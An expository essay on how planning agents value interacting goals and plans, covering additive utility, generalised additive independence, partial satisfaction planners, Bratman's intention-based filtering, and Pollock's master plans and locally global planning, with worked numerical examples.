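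This redescription works because the four utilities divide into two pairs with the same sum, 6 + 0 and 4 + 2. Utilities always divide this way when the values of two independent yes-or-no parts add up, because the value of having both plus the value of having neither equals the value of having only the first plus the value of having only the second. The shoes have utilities of 100, 5, 5 and 0, and the taxis have utilities of 50, 50, 50 and 0. Neither set divides into two pairs with the same sum, so neither can be redescribed using two independent yes-or-no parts whose values add up.

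A defender of additivity could go further and drop the requirement that the parts be independent goals. Schwarz points out that any proposition is equivalent to the conjunction of itself with itself, so if values always added up in conjunctions, everything would be worth twice its own value. He therefore suggests that additivity should apply only to parts that don't overlap. On the definition he discusses, two propositions overlap if there is a possibility that both rule out. "The first taxi comes" and "the second taxi comes" overlap because each rules out the possibility that no taxi comes, so adding their values to get 100 counts the overlap twice.

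To avoid overlap, we can let each part rule out just one of the four possible outcomes. Ruling out "no taxi comes" is worth 50, and ruling out any of the other three is worth nothing. If both taxis come, the other three outcomes are ruled out, including "no taxi comes", so the total is 50. The total is also 50 if only one taxi comes, and 0 if neither does. These totals are right because the traveller wants at least one taxi, and the sum now counts that only once.

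But the same method fits any utilities. With four outcomes, we have four totals to match and can choose the values of four parts, so the equations always have a solution. The defender can therefore keep the principle that values add up, but we must know the value of each whole outcome before we can work out the values of its parts. The sum therefore doesn't help an agent avoid valuing whole outcomes.

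### Adding over small groups of goals

In practice, an agent can usually value its goals in groups instead of valuing every goal separately or every combination. Somebody who wants a pair of shoes and a ride to the airport can value the shoes as one group and the taxis as another, and add the two totals. One taxi and the pair of shoes are then worth 50 + 100 = 150. The two groups must be additively independent of each other, but the goals within a group can interact in any way.

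Groups can also overlap. Say a flight to Hawaii is worth 100, a hotel room there adds 60 if the traveller has a flight, and a hire car adds 30 if the traveller has a flight. The room and the car are worthless without the flight. The utility is

u = f(flight, hotel) + g(flight, car)

where f is 100 for the flight alone and 160 for the flight and the hotel, g is 30 for the flight and the car, and both are 0 otherwise. All three together are worth 190. The flight belongs to both groups because it affects the value of the room and of the car. Once the traveller has the flight, the room and the car pass the lottery test, since an even chance of both or neither is worth (190 + 100)/2 = 145, and an even chance of exactly one or exactly the other is worth (160 + 130)/2 = 145.

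Bacchus and Grove call the condition for such sums generalised additive independence. If Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the groups, the agent must be indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities to every combination within each group. They prove that this is equivalent to a utility function of the form

u = f₁(Z₁) + f₂(Z₂) + … + fₖ(Zₖ)

Ordinary additive independence between single goals is the special case in which every group has one member.

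Ten yes-or-no goals have 1,024 combinations. If the goals form a chain in which each interacts only with its neighbours, an agent can value every combination using nine pairs of neighbours, which takes at most 9 × 4 = 36 numbers. To work out expected utility, it also needs only the probabilities of the combinations within each pair.

An agent can look for suitable groups by checking pairs of goals. Bacchus and Grove represent the goals as points in a graph and join two points if the agent cares about the correlation between those goals even when all the others are fixed. In the Hawaii example, lines join the flight to the hotel and to the car. Bacchus and Grove prove that the utility function is a sum over the largest sets of points that are all joined to one another. But the graph can miss useful structure. If three goals interact in pairs but have no further interaction as a trio, the graph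 is a triangle. The theorem then gives a single group of three, although three groups of two would be enough.

Every utility function satisfies the general condition if one group contains all the goals, but then the sum has only one term and the agent must still value whole combinations. The condition is useful only if the groups are small, and whether they can be small depends on what the agent wants.

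### Choosing which goals to pursue

Partial satisfaction planning is the branch of automated planning in which a program can leave some goals unachieved. Benton, Do and Kambhampati (2008), in *Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning*, study the version that uses net-benefit valuation.

In an example from Benton and colleagues, a truck at A carries three packages, and there are customers at B, C, D and E. Deliveries are worth 50 at B, 100 at C, 300 at D and 100 at E. Driving between A and B costs 40, between A and C 90, between A and E 120, and between C and D 200. Because there are only three packages for four customers, their program, SapaPS, can't select every worthwhile delivery and then look for a route. Instead, it considers different sets of goals while it searches for a plan. It starts from the plan of doing nothing and keeps the best plan found so far, so it can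 return a usable answer whenever its time runs out.

They say the best plan is to drive from A to C, then D, then E. By their own figures, driving from A to E and then D is better. This route gives up the delivery at C, worth 100, but replaces the two roads through C, which cost 290, with the road from A to E, which costs 120. Both routes use the road between D and E, so the second is 70 better whatever that road costs.

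The goals are independent in utility but dependent in cost. The delivery at C is worth 100 in every plan, but the cost of adding it depends on the truck's route. On its own, the delivery costs 90, so it is worth making. It costs nothing extra if the truck is already driving to D through C. If the truck has gone to D through E, continuing to C costs 200, which is more than the delivery is worth.

The two kinds of dependence are easy to confuse because they can lead to the same choices. Suppose delivering a parcel and a letter to the same village is worth 30 each, and the trip costs 40. Delivering only one yields −10, while delivering both yields 60 − 40 = 20. The courier should therefore deliver both or neither, which looks like the preference for a pair of shoes. The lottery test can distinguish the two cases if we suppose that somebody else makes the deliveries for free. An even chance of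 both or neither is then worth 30, and so is an even chance of only the parcel or only the letter. If the courier later finds a free way to deliver the letter alone, that delivery is worth 30, whereas a free left shoe is still worth only 5.

Net-benefit valuation handles the shared trip correctly, but only if the agent evaluates the whole plan and so counts the cost of each action once, however many goals that action serves. An agent that counted the full 40 against each delivery would make neither, and the same can happen when the deliveries belong to plans adopted separately. With the shoes, net-benefit valuation fails even for a whole plan, because the error is in the values of the goals.

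### Programs that allow goals to interact

*Planning with Goal Utility Dependencies* (Do, Benton and colleagues, 2007) criticises the assumption that goal values add up and presents two planning programs that don't need it. It describes the goals using generalised additive independence, in which the user gives a value to each goal and an adjustment to any set of goals that interact. The program then adds up the values of the goals a plan achieves and the adjustments for every set it achieves in full. In the shoe example, each shoe has a value of 5 and the pair adds 90. In the taxi example, each taxi has a value of 50 and having both adds −50.

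The first program, iPUD, turns the whole problem into an integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities whose unknowns must be whole numbers. As Benton's thesis *Partial Satisfaction Planning* (2012) describes, each set of interacting goals has a variable that is 1 if the plan achieves every goal in the set and 0 otherwise. A standard solver then looks for the plan with the highest total value minus the cost of its actions. The result is the best plan up to a given length, but a longer plan could be better.

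The second program, SPUDS, builds plans one action at a time and estimates how much further benefit it could get from each state it reaches. To do this, it first finds a plan for the remaining goals while ignoring anything an action would undo, so a truck that drives from A to B still counts as being at A. It records which actions contribute to which goals. It then solves a small integer program to find the most valuable part of that simplified plan, accounting for shared actions and interacting goals. The estimate can be wrong, so SPUDS can't guarantee the best plan when it uses this method.

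They tested the programs on 80 problems, 20 from each of four standard domains:

- Zenotravel, in which aircraft carry people between cities, and having certain people in certain places together changes the value of a plan.
- TPP, in which trucks buy goods at markets, and some goods are worth more together, as wood, nails, a hammer and a saw are to somebody building a crate.
- Satellite, in which satellites take pictures, and several pictures can form a valuable mosaic but some sets of pictures reduce the value of the plan.
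- Rovers, in which vehicles collect images and samples, and some of the data is redundant.

For comparison, the experiment also included a version of SapaPS that counted the interactions when it scored a state but ignored them when it estimated what to do next. Every program had ten minutes for each problem.

SapaPS did badly in Zenotravel and TPP, where a single goal often cost more to achieve than it was worth alone. It tended to reject such goals one at a time, like a shopper who refuses to pay 20 for a left shoe, then 20 for a right shoe, and misses a pair worth 100. SPUDS, with the estimate described above, found a better plan than any other method on 22 of the 80 problems, and on 45 it found the best plan or one within 0.1 per cent of it. iPUD did well on several Rovers problems but had difficulty finding good plans for large problems and for those whose best plans were long.

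SPUDS took between 3 and 200 times as long as SapaPS to evaluate each state, so it examined far fewer possibilities in the same time, but it still did better overall. The researchers generated the costs, values and interactions at random, within ranges they chose to make the interactions matter. The results are therefore good evidence that a planner should account for known interactions, but they don't show how often real goals interact this strongly.

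Russell and Holden (2010), in *Handling Goal Utility Dependencies in a Satisfiability Framework*, used another method, which gave a general-purpose solver a penalty for every action and a penalty for each group of goals. The second penalty is the difference between the most the group could be worth and what the plan achieved, so it is 95 for somebody who ends up with only a left shoe. They compared this method with their own version of iPUD, built on a free solver because they had no access to the commercial one. Their method solved two to three times as many subproblems as that version in some domains and fewer in others, though by a smaller margin.

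In a more extreme example of theirs than the taxis, a buyer wants one set of chairs, and a second set makes the room crowded and hazardous. If one set is worth 60 and two are worth 40, the second set reduces the buyer's utility by 20. Buying a particular set is not a goal in Wellman and Doyle's sense, because having it is better only if the buyer doesn't have the other. In the entries that Do and colleagues use, the adjustment for having both is −80, which reduces the sum of the separate values from 120 to 40.

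The right adjustment may also change from one problem to the next. Estlin and Gaines, in *An Optimization Framework for Interdependent Planning Goals*, criticise planning systems that keep the relations between goals the same in every problem, because achieving related goals together may increase a goal's utility in one problem and reduce it in another. A scientist studying one rock in detail may value a second picture of it more than the first, while one surveying a whole valley may consider the second picture a waste of the rover's memory.

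## How do an agent's other plans change the value of a new one?

Goals that interact can belong to different plans. If a traveller booked a taxi last week, that booking largely determines what a second one would be worth today. Most agents, most of the time, have already decided to do several other things and must carry out any new plan alongside them.

### Deliberating against a background of plans

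The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of intention around this fact. In his view, adopting a plan is a commitment that shapes a person's later reasoning as well as their actions. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the theory into a design for artificial agents. (Martha Pollack is a computer scientist, not the philosopher John Pollock.) An agent that plans to attend a meeting no longer has to weigh everything it could do that day. It has to work out how to get there, it can ignore options that would make it miss the meeting, and when it plans anything else it can usually assume that it will attend.

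Agents need help with deliberation because it takes time, and the longer they deliberate, the more likely it is that some change in the world will make their conclusions out of date. Decision theorists usually start from a list of options and ask which is best, while planning researchers start from a goal and look for a way to reach it. Neither group had paid much attention to this problem. An agent's existing plans reduce the work by giving it a definite problem to solve and by ruling out many of the options.

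An agent's existing plans can change the value of a new one only if the agent doesn't keep reconsidering them. They also have to leave details open, because an agent can't foresee enough to settle everything in advance. It might decide to buy a book without deciding how to get to the shop or how to pay. Whether a new plan conflicts with this one depends on how much the agent has filled in. Spending all its cash at lunch would conflict with a plan to buy the book with cash, but not with a plan that leaves the payment method open, since the agent could use a credit card.

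In the design, a new option first goes through a compatibility filter, which blocks anything that conflicts with the agent's existing plans. The agent deliberates only about the options that get through. The filter has to take much less computation than deliberation, or it would save nothing. Bratman and colleagues suggest checking only whether the option overlaps with existing plans in time and place. They would also accept a filter that sometimes lets through a conflicting option or blocks a compatible one.

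Whether two plans are compatible can depend on how the agent carries them out. *Agents for Dynamic Plan Management* (Pollack, 2001) describes programs that work out which extra constraints would keep a new plan consistent with the old ones. Suppose an agent has a dentist's appointment from three to four, and a one-hour meeting can take place any time between two and five. The meeting fits only if it starts at two or four, so the agent has to adopt that constraint along with the meeting.

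### When to reopen a plan

An agent that never considered options that conflict with its plans would miss emergencies and bargains. Bratman and colleagues therefore add an override, a set of conditions under which the agent reconsiders an existing plan instead of dismissing the new option. They illustrate it with six scenarios about Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. In each, Rosie sets out to fix a video display by replacing the picture tube, and takes a new tube along.

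| What the robot finds | Does it reconsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Yes | It turns up the contrast, which saves far more than the deliberation costs |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repair is slightly better, but not by enough to pay for a complicated comparison |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | It keeps its plan, so the deliberation was wasted |
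| A spare tube that is worse than the one it brought | No | It saves the cost of a pointless comparison |
| A spare tube that is slightly better and easy to compare | No | It misses an improvement that was worth the trouble |
| A spare tube that is slightly better, when comparing would crowd out important work | No | It is right to carry on |

In the last case the robot uses the worse of two tubes without having made a mistake, because comparing and switching would together have cost more than they gained. As a rough rule, reconsidering is worthwhile if

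q × g > d

where q is the chance that deliberation will change the plan, g is the average gain when it does, and d is the cost of deliberating. With a one in five chance of gaining 20, the agent should spend up to 4 on finding out.

Ideally, an agent would deliberate only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change. Bratman and colleagues say this is impossible, and that if a designer could build such an agent, it might as well skip the deliberation and choose the new option. In practice, the designer has to pick conditions for deliberating that work well on the whole. If picture tubes are expensive, the robot should usually reconsider before using one, even though it will sometimes waste its time. If the available tubes are all much alike, it should usually carry on, even though it will sometimes miss a small improvement.

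An option that passes the filter is compatible with the agent's existing plans. Those plans may still make it much better or much worse than it would otherwise be, and the filter doesn't measure this.

### The cost of an option in context

Horty and Pollack (2001) took up this question within Bratman's framework in *Evaluating new options in the context of existing plans*. They object that the standard theory of rational choice evaluates options in isolation, although existing plans can make an option more or less desirable. An example from Pollack shows both effects. An agent has to catch a plane tomorrow afternoon and hasn't decided whether to take a taxi or a cheaper shuttle van to the airport. It then has the option of attending a lunchtime meeting.

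Suppose an agent with a flight to catch plans to take a van to the airport for 15. A taxi would cost 40. The agent is then invited to a meeting worth 20. If the meeting is at the agent's office and will end too late for the van, attending adds 25 to the cost of getting to the airport, so the meeting's net value is 20 − 25 = −5. If there is only a 0.6 chance that it will end too late, and the agent can switch to a taxi at the last minute, the average extra cost is 0.6 × 25 = 15, so the agent should attend. If the meeting is instead at an airport hotel, the agent is going to the airport anyway and gains the full 20, while an agent with no flight would have to spend 30 on the van there and back and should decline.

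The travel plan affects the value of the meeting even though the plan is unfinished. An agent that had settled on the taxi would lose nothing by staying late at the office, while one that had bought a non-refundable van ticket would have to pay the full taxi fare of 40 as well. Agents with the same flight, invitation and preferences can therefore have good reasons to answer the invitation differently.

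Standard decision theory doesn't isolate options, because an outcome that includes everything the agent cares about already includes the taxi fare. But the agent has to combine the meeting with its travel plan before it can work out that outcome, and Horty and Pollack study how a real agent could do this. According to Pollack, they developed an "anytime" algorithm for this, which can stop early and still return a usable answer.

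The savings in such cases often come from merging steps. Cox and Durfee (2002), in *Discovering and Exploiting Synergy Between Hierarchical Planning Agents*, report that Horty and Pollack rely on a definition of merging by Qiang Yang. A single step μ can replace a group of steps Σ if

pre(μ) ⊆ pre(Σ), post(Σ) ⊆ post(μ) and cost(μ) < cost(Σ)

where pre is the set of conditions that must hold beforehand and post is the set of effects. In other words, the replacement requires nothing extra, achieves everything that the group would have achieved, and costs less. One ride to the airport can replace two if the agent would otherwise have gone once for the meeting and again for the plane.

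Cox and Durfee apply the idea to plans that belong to different agents. In their example, one robot cleans a kitchen and another cleans the floors of the whole house. If the floor robot sweeps the kitchen, the kitchen robot can go straight to mopping. But if the floor robot first takes the shared broom to another room, the kitchen robot has to wait for it. Merging the sweeping steps also has disadvantages. The floor robot must commit to sweeping, although it might have preferred to vacuum, and the kitchen robot can't mop until the sweeping is finished. A merged step can satisfy Yang's definition and still be a bad idea if the delay matters more than the saving.

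Cox and Durfee also describe a method by Clement for attaching costs to a plan that still has gaps. Each unfinished step has a minimum and a maximum cost. If any one of several subplans would do, the range runs from the lowest minimum to the highest maximum. If all of them are necessary, the minimums add up and so do the maximums. For example, getting to the airport by van or taxi costs between 15 and 40. If checking in a bag costs between 5 and 10, the two steps together cost between 20 and 50. With such a range, an agent could adopt any option worth more than its maximum cost and reject any option worth less than its minimum cost without filling in the details. It would have to fill in more of the plan only for options in between.

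So far, the agent's other plans have affected only the cost of a new one. Pollack explains that the work with Horty concentrated on options whose benefit is known but whose cost the agent has to discover. The lunchtime meeting is such an option, but an existing plan can also change what a goal is worth.

### The master plan

John Pollock's account allows the value of the goal, the costs and the chance of success all to depend on the agent's other plans. He merges all the plans that the agent has adopted and not yet carried out into a single master plan. Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, defines the marginal expected value of a new plan P, given a master plan M, as

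MEV(P, M) = EV(M + P) − EV(M)

EV is expected utility, and M + P is the master plan with P merged into it. If the marginal expected value is positive, adding P improves the master plan. For an agent with no other plans, the comparison is between P and doing nothing.

Suppose the courier is considering recharging the van's battery. Recharging is worth 40 and normally costs 15, so its expected utility is 25 if the courier has no other plans. If the courier already plans to take the ring road, which passes the charger, recharging requires no detour and its cost falls to 5. If a garage is going to replace the battery that afternoon, a full charge is worth only 5.

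| Plans already adopted | Value of a full charge | Cost of recharging | Marginal expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Delivery by the ring road | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| Battery replacement in the afternoon | 5 | 15 | −10 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The delivery by the ring road has an expected utility of 75. Adding 25 for recharging would give 100, but merging the two plans gives 110. A courier who relied on the figure of 25 would also recharge on the day of the battery replacement and lose 10 by doing so. Recalculating the cost but keeping the benefit at 40 would not prevent this mistake, because the cost on that day is still 15.

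The plan to recharge can also change which route is best. On a frosty morning, when the chance of crop damage is only 0.15, the shortcut across the field is worth 89 − 0.15 × 60 = 80, which is more than the ring road's 75. But the shortcut doesn't pass the charger. With recharging included, the shortcut is worth 80 + 25 = 105 and the ring road is worth 75 + 35 = 110, so the courier should take the ring road. If the courier chose the best route before considering whether to recharge, it would wrongly take the shortcut.

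A plan's marginal expected value also depends on the order in which the agent considers its plans. At a fee of 15, the traveller's first taxi booking adds 15, and a second booking with a different firm adds −3. If the traveller had called the firms in the opposite order, the figures would be the other way round, although the firms are identical. Only the total is the same in both cases:

MEV(P, M) + MEV(Q, M + P) = EV(M + P + Q) − EV(M)

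We can ask what a second taxi would add to the first, but each taxi's share of the total of 12 depends on the order in which they are counted.

### Four kinds of interference

If two plans don't affect each other, the expected utility of carrying out both is the sum of their separate expected utilities. Pollock calls this decision-theoretic independence, and calls any failure of it interference. He distinguishes four kinds of interference.

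One plan can lower the chance that a step in another plan has its intended effect. The second plan relies on a probability

prob(subgoal / action & C)

where C stands for the circumstances that the earlier parts of the plan make likely. Interference occurs if the first plan makes some further circumstance C\* likely and the probability changes when C\* is added. For example, the courier plans to phone the recipient from the road to get the code for the gate, and has a 0.95 chance of getting through. Playing music on the phone all morning would run down its battery and lower that chance to 0.60. If a delivery worth 100 depends on the code, the music costs the courier 35. In *Against Optimality*, Pollock also points out that an agent may be unable even to attempt a step, for instance because its other plans have used up the battery power that the step needs.

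A step can also work but its result not last. The relevant probability is that the subgoal is still true when the agent needs it, given that it was true earlier. The courier might fill the van's tank in the evening for an early start. The tank will almost certainly still be full at dawn if the van stays in the yard, but it may well not be if the courier lends the van to a friend overnight. Classical planners check for cases in which one plan is sure to undo the result of another. Pollock treats these as the extreme case, in which the probability falls to zero.

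The third kind of interference changes the value of a goal or of a side effect. In Pollock's example, the goal of eating a dish of vanilla ice cream is worth much less to an agent who already plans to eat a dill pickle first, even though the ice cream is just as likely and just as easy to get. In his notation, U(G/C & C\*) ≠ U(G/C), where G is eating the ice cream and C\* is having just eaten the pickle. The planned battery replacement likewise reduces the value of a full charge. Side effects can change in value too. The noise of drum practice bothers nobody in an empty house, but it becomes a problem if the drummer has also agreed to look after a sleeping baby. Other plans can also change execution costs, since delivering a package is harder if an earlier plan has taken the agent to the other side of town.

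Finally, plans can share steps, so that the agent takes a step only once and it serves both plans. Pollock calls this the good kind of interference. He thinks an agent should usually decide whether to share a step when it merges the plans, because the decision depends on the expected value of the merged plan. The exception is a step that the agent lacks the resources to take twice. The agent then knows, while still constructing the plans, that they will have to share it.

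An agent can sometimes remove harmful interference between its plans by fixing their order. Suppose the ice cream is worth 10, or 2 after a pickle, and the pickle is worth 4 at any time. Eating the pickle first gives 6, and eating the ice cream first gives 14. Pollock gives two ways to value the pair of plans when the agent hasn't settled the order. *Locally Global Planning* averages over the possible orders, weighted by how likely each is, which gives 10 if both are equally likely. *Against Optimality* uses the worst order, which gives 6, and argues that an agent should rule out orders it finds worse than others. By either method, the value rises to 14 once the agent decides to eat the ice cream first.

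### Damage to plans already adopted

A new plan can look good on its own, even after the agent has allowed for its circumstances, and still make the agent worse off by damaging an older plan. As Pollock points out, the agent can't detect this by calculating the expected utility of the new plan alone.

Suppose a colleague asks to borrow the courier's trolley for the day. Considered alone, lending it has no downside and earns the courier a favour worth 20, so its expected utility is 20. But the parcel is too heavy to unload without the trolley. If the courier lends it and still sets out on the ring road, the drive has a utility of −20 and the parcel doesn't arrive, so the value of the delivery plan falls from 75 to −20. The master plan is then worth 20 − 20 = 0, and the marginal expected value of lending the trolley is 0 − 75 = −75.

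Cancelling the delivery would save the cost of the drive, but it would leave the courier with a favour worth 20 instead of a delivery worth 75. If the favour were worth more than 75, the courier would do better to lend the trolley and cancel the delivery. An agent therefore has to consider withdrawing old plans as well as adding new ones, and Pollock's rule for revising the master plan allows both.

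The late meeting at the office also causes a loss in this way. If the agent attends, it must complete its travel plan with a taxi, which accounts for the entire loss of 25.

### Assuming independence until there is a reason not to

An agent with hundreds of plans can't recalculate all their values every time it thinks of running an errand. Pollock therefore recommends that the agent assume a new plan is independent of the rest unless it finds a reason to think otherwise. Its first estimate of the new plan's marginal expected value is then the plan's expected utility by itself. The courier first values recharging at 25, then lowers this to −10 after remembering the appointment at the garage.

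To find interference, the agent looks for anything in the master plan that would change a probability or utility the new plan depends on. If it finds something, it merges the plans involved, evaluates them together, and continues to assume that this group is independent of everything else. Pollock thinks people plan in much the same way, finding something that seems to work and worrying later about how it fits with the rest. He admits that nobody has yet shown that a program could carry out the search efficiently.

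His case for the assumption has two parts, one for probabilities and one for utilities. For probabilities, he argues that it is reasonable to expect extra information to make no difference unless there is a definite reason to think that it does. For utilities, he defines the value of a state of affairs S in circumstances C as the amount that it adds:

U(S/C) = U(S & C) − U(C)

He argues that an agent should presume that this equals U(S), the value of S by itself. If the two differed too often, the agent couldn't calculate the utility of a complicated combination from the utilities of its parts, and decision-theoretic reasoning would be impossible.

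This second argument shows how much an agent needs the assumption, but gives little reason to think it is true. Pollock also defends it more directly. He thinks of value as something that states of affairs cause, and says we may presume that one thing doesn't affect another until we have evidence that it does. That presumption is plausible for having a haircut and renewing a passport, but less so for two deliveries on the same afternoon, because they need the same van and driver.

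Some interference is also hard to find because it involves many plans at once. Suppose the courier has eight free hours and nine possible errands, each of which takes an hour and is worth 10. Any two errands fit into the day, so comparing the ninth with each of the others reveals no conflict. The ninth errand has an expected utility of 10 by itself, but it adds nothing once the courier has planned the other eight, because running it would mean dropping another errand worth 10.

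## How should an agent choose between plans of different scope?

A courier who values nine errands one at a time misses that only eight fit into the day. Planning all nine together would avoid this mistake, but the courier would then have to compare plans that differ in scope, such as one for a single errand and one for a whole day. Pollock argues that picking the plan with the higher expected utility is the wrong way to choose between them, even if every expected utility is correct.

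### Gold and silver

Pollock begins with a rule he attributes to classical decision theory, that an agent should choose actions one at a time and take whichever has the highest expected utility. His counterexample is an agent that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a one-ton truck. Both loads fit, but carrying them together might damage the springs. Suppose delivering the gold is worth 100, delivering the silver is worth 80, each trip costs 10, and overloading the truck has a 30 per cent chance of causing damage that costs 100.

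| What the agent does | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Takes only the gold | 100 − 10 = 90 |
| Takes only the silver | 80 − 10 = 70 |
| Takes both on one trip | 180 − 10 − 30 = 140 |
| Takes the gold, then comes back for the silver | 180 − 20 = 160 |

The overloaded trip is the best single trip. But if there is time for two trips, the agent should make two, because the extra trip reduces the value by 10 but avoids an expected loss of 30. Neither of those trips is better on its own than the overloaded one. Pollock concludes that an agent should choose between plans, and that an action is rational when it belongs to a rationally chosen plan.

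Someone who prefers to choose actions one at a time could answer that taking the gold now is worth more than 90, because the agent may come back for the silver. If the probability of coming back is p, taking the gold now is worth 90 + 70p, which is more than 140 if p is above about 0.71. This calculation gives the right answer for an agent that can predict its own later choices. But such an agent usually expects to come back because it has already adopted the plan of making two trips.

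### Why no local plan is best

An agent could apply the old rule to plans and adopt whichever has the highest expected utility. It needs to choose only between plans that compete, since it can adopt both if they don't. Two plans compete if carrying out one makes the other impossible. Pollock also counts two plans as competitors if merging them gives a plan with a lower expected utility than at least one of them has alone.

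His example is an office robot that has to copy a document and deliver it to either of two offices. It could deliver a copy to both, but only one office needs it. Say a delivery is worth 50, minus 10 for office 1 or 15 for office 2. The single-delivery plans are then worth 40 and 35, and delivering to both is worth only 50 − 25 = 25. The robot should apparently choose office 1.

Now add an unrelated errand. Recharging the battery is worth 25 after costs, and fetching the mail is worth 20.

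| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Deliver to office 1 | 40 |
| Deliver to office 2, then recharge | 60 |
| Deliver to office 1, then recharge | 65 |
| Deliver to office 2, recharge, then fetch the mail | 80 |

Each plan in the table competes with the one above it and has a higher expected utility. The exception is delivering to office 1 and recharging, which extends the plan of delivering to office 1 alone and so doesn't compete with it. Going to office 2 is worth 5 less than going to office 1, so adding any independent errand worth more than 5 to the office 2 plan reverses the order. If a plan is acceptable only when no competitor has a higher expected utility, the robot can't accept any of these plans. Pollock thinks this will be true of nearly all local plans, since an agent can nearly always find something else worth doing.

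The argument depends on that supply of errands. If recharging and fetching the mail were the only other things worth doing, the robot could deliver to office 1 and do both, for a total of 85, and no other plan would be better. But that plan covers everything the robot could usefully do, so it is hardly local.

A plan to make a delivery and recharge should not be excluded from comparison with the delivery alone merely because it joins two unrelated things. Pollock points out that the plan to make two trips with the truck also joins two unrelated deliveries, and it is the plan the agent ought to choose. If such combinations were banned, the agent would have to overload the truck.

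Adding the same errands to both plans is more promising. Office 1 is then worth 5 more than office 2, with or without the recharge. But if the charger is next to office 2, recharging is worth 10 more on that route, so office 2 with a recharge is worth 70 and office 1 with a recharge is still worth 65. The robot therefore has to know which errands to include before it can compare the offices.

The robot also cannot start by listing a set of alternatives and picking the best, as classical decision theory assumes it can. Pollock imagines choosing something borrowed and something blue for a wedding, where two borrowed things or two blue things would be too many. Suppose the candidates are a borrowed necklace, a borrowed blue scarf and a pair of blue shoes. The scarf competes with both the necklace and the shoes, but the necklace and the shoes don't compete with each other. A list of everything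 that competes with the scarf would therefore include the necklace and the shoes, which the person should choose together.

### Comparing complete plans

All these reversals depend on extending a plan, so one solution is to compare only universal plans, which specify what the agent will do in every situation for the rest of its existence. Any two different universal plans conflict somewhere, and neither can be extended, so the agent can compare their expected utilities directly.

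Leonard Savage called the complete decision problem the "grand world" and called simplified versions that leave out some detail "small worlds". According to Pollock, Savage considered the idea that rational choices should be between universal plans, but rejected it because the real world is too complex. An agent can safely make its decisions separately in a small world where no decision has any bearing on another, but it is hard for the agent to know that it is in such a world.

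Markov decision processes express the same idea in a form that a computer can use. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. The solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every state. Two policies for the same problem cover the same states, so neither can rank higher just because it covers an errand outside the other's scope.

Pollock replies that this leaves the designer with the same difficulty in deciding what to include in the model. The best policy for a small problem may differ from the best policy for a larger problem that contains it. For the courier on the frosty morning, the shortcut was the best route until the decision also included recharging the van. To be sure that nothing outside the model would change the answer, the designer would have to model everything.

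Pollock then argues that a universal plan would be too large, because it must choose an action for every situation the agent can distinguish. Suppose an agent takes account of only 300 facts about its situation, far fewer than people do, and each fact is either true or false. The agent can distinguish 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰. That is about a trillion times the number of elementary particles in the universe, according to an estimate Pollock cites (10⁷⁸).

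### Three hundred greasy blocks

Pollock illustrates this with a puzzle that people find easy. There are 300 numbered blocks on a table and a button for each. Pushing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove that block, and the agent earns $100 if the block is removed. Each block has a 0.5 chance of being greasy. The arm always removes a clean block but removes a greasy one only a tenth of the time. The agent has 300 turns in which to push a button or do nothing, and between turns it can pay $1 to see which blocks are left.

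The best plan is to push each button once and never look. A first push has a 0.55 chance of removing the block, so it is worth 0.55 × 100 − 2 = $53. If the push fails, the block must be greasy, so pushing its button again is worth only 0.1 × 100 − 2 = $8. The agent always has an untouched block to try instead. The whole plan is worth $15,900 on average.

Everyone Pollock gave this problem to solved it quickly. He reports that none of the decision-theoretic planning programs he had surveyed a few years earlier could solve it, and that most couldn't even represent it. The table alone has 2⁶⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10¹⁸⁰, because each block may be present or absent and greasy or clean. The agent can't see which blocks are greasy, so its policy has to depend on what it has learned so far, and Pollock puts the number of states of knowledge it could reach at more than 10⁷⁴⁴. He says people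 succeed partly because they need to consider only the states their own plan could lead to.

But the puzzle also counts against him, because "Push each button once and never look" is a complete plan that fits on one line. People find it because the blocks are all alike and don't affect one another, so they can solve the problem for one block and repeat the answer. The puzzle shows that an agent shouldn't list every state, but not that it can't have a complete plan.

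Structured models exploit regularities of this kind. Boutilier and colleagues describe the states of their office robot by its location, the tidiness of the lab, and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee. That makes 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states, but the robot's policy doesn't need 400 entries because they write it as a tree of questions. If somebody wants coffee, and the robot has some and is in the user's office, it delivers the coffee. This branch covers 20 states, because the tidiness of the lab and the facts about mail make no difference there. If the robot has the coffee but is elsewhere, it heads for the office, first picking up any waiting mail if it is in the mailroom.

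Boutilier and colleagues caution that a compact description doesn't guarantee that a program can solve the problem efficiently, and that for arbitrary decision problems even a roughly optimal policy is generally infeasible to find. They are hopeful because many realistic problems have a lot of structure. Pollock accepts that a well-behaved world would allow shorter universal plans, and that a mail robot might manage with one, but he calls it "preposterous" to expect the same for a real agent that has to handle everything it might meet.

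Pollock's better argument doesn't depend on the number of states. He imagines a rover on an unfamiliar planet discovering that sand of a certain colour is loose enough to trap it. Somebody could in principle have written a policy for that discovery in advance, but only by thinking of it and everything else the rover might learn. Reasoning in such a world has no natural end, so the agent never knows that it has found the best plan. *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* (Pollock, 2003) argues that even if somebody could define the best plan, it would be unreasonable to require an agent to find it. The reply from structured models does not defeat this version of the argument.

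Universal plans therefore answer the purely logical objection by defining a sense in which one course of action is better than every other, provided a best one exists. But they don't give an agent in a large and partly unknown world a way to decide what to do next.

### Changing the plan the agent already has

Pollock's alternative, locally global planning, is to compare successive versions of the master plan. The master plan covers only what the agent has decided so far, so it is far smaller than a universal plan. Thirty plans of ten instructions each make a master plan of 300 instructions. If each instruction depends on a different condition, a universal plan for the same conditions would need 2³⁰⁰ instructions.

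His first attempt at a rule is to adopt a plan if and only if its marginal expected value is positive. This fails when a new plan should replace an old one. A robot truck that plans to refuel at one station and then finds a cheaper one gains nothing by planning to visit both, since it can fill its tank only once. Pollock therefore lets a change C delete some plans and add others at the same time. If M is the master plan and MΔC is the master plan after the change, the rule is

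make change C if and only if EV(MΔC) > EV(M)

The agent with the truck can now delete the overloaded trip and add the two separate trips, which raises the value of its master plan from 140 to 160.

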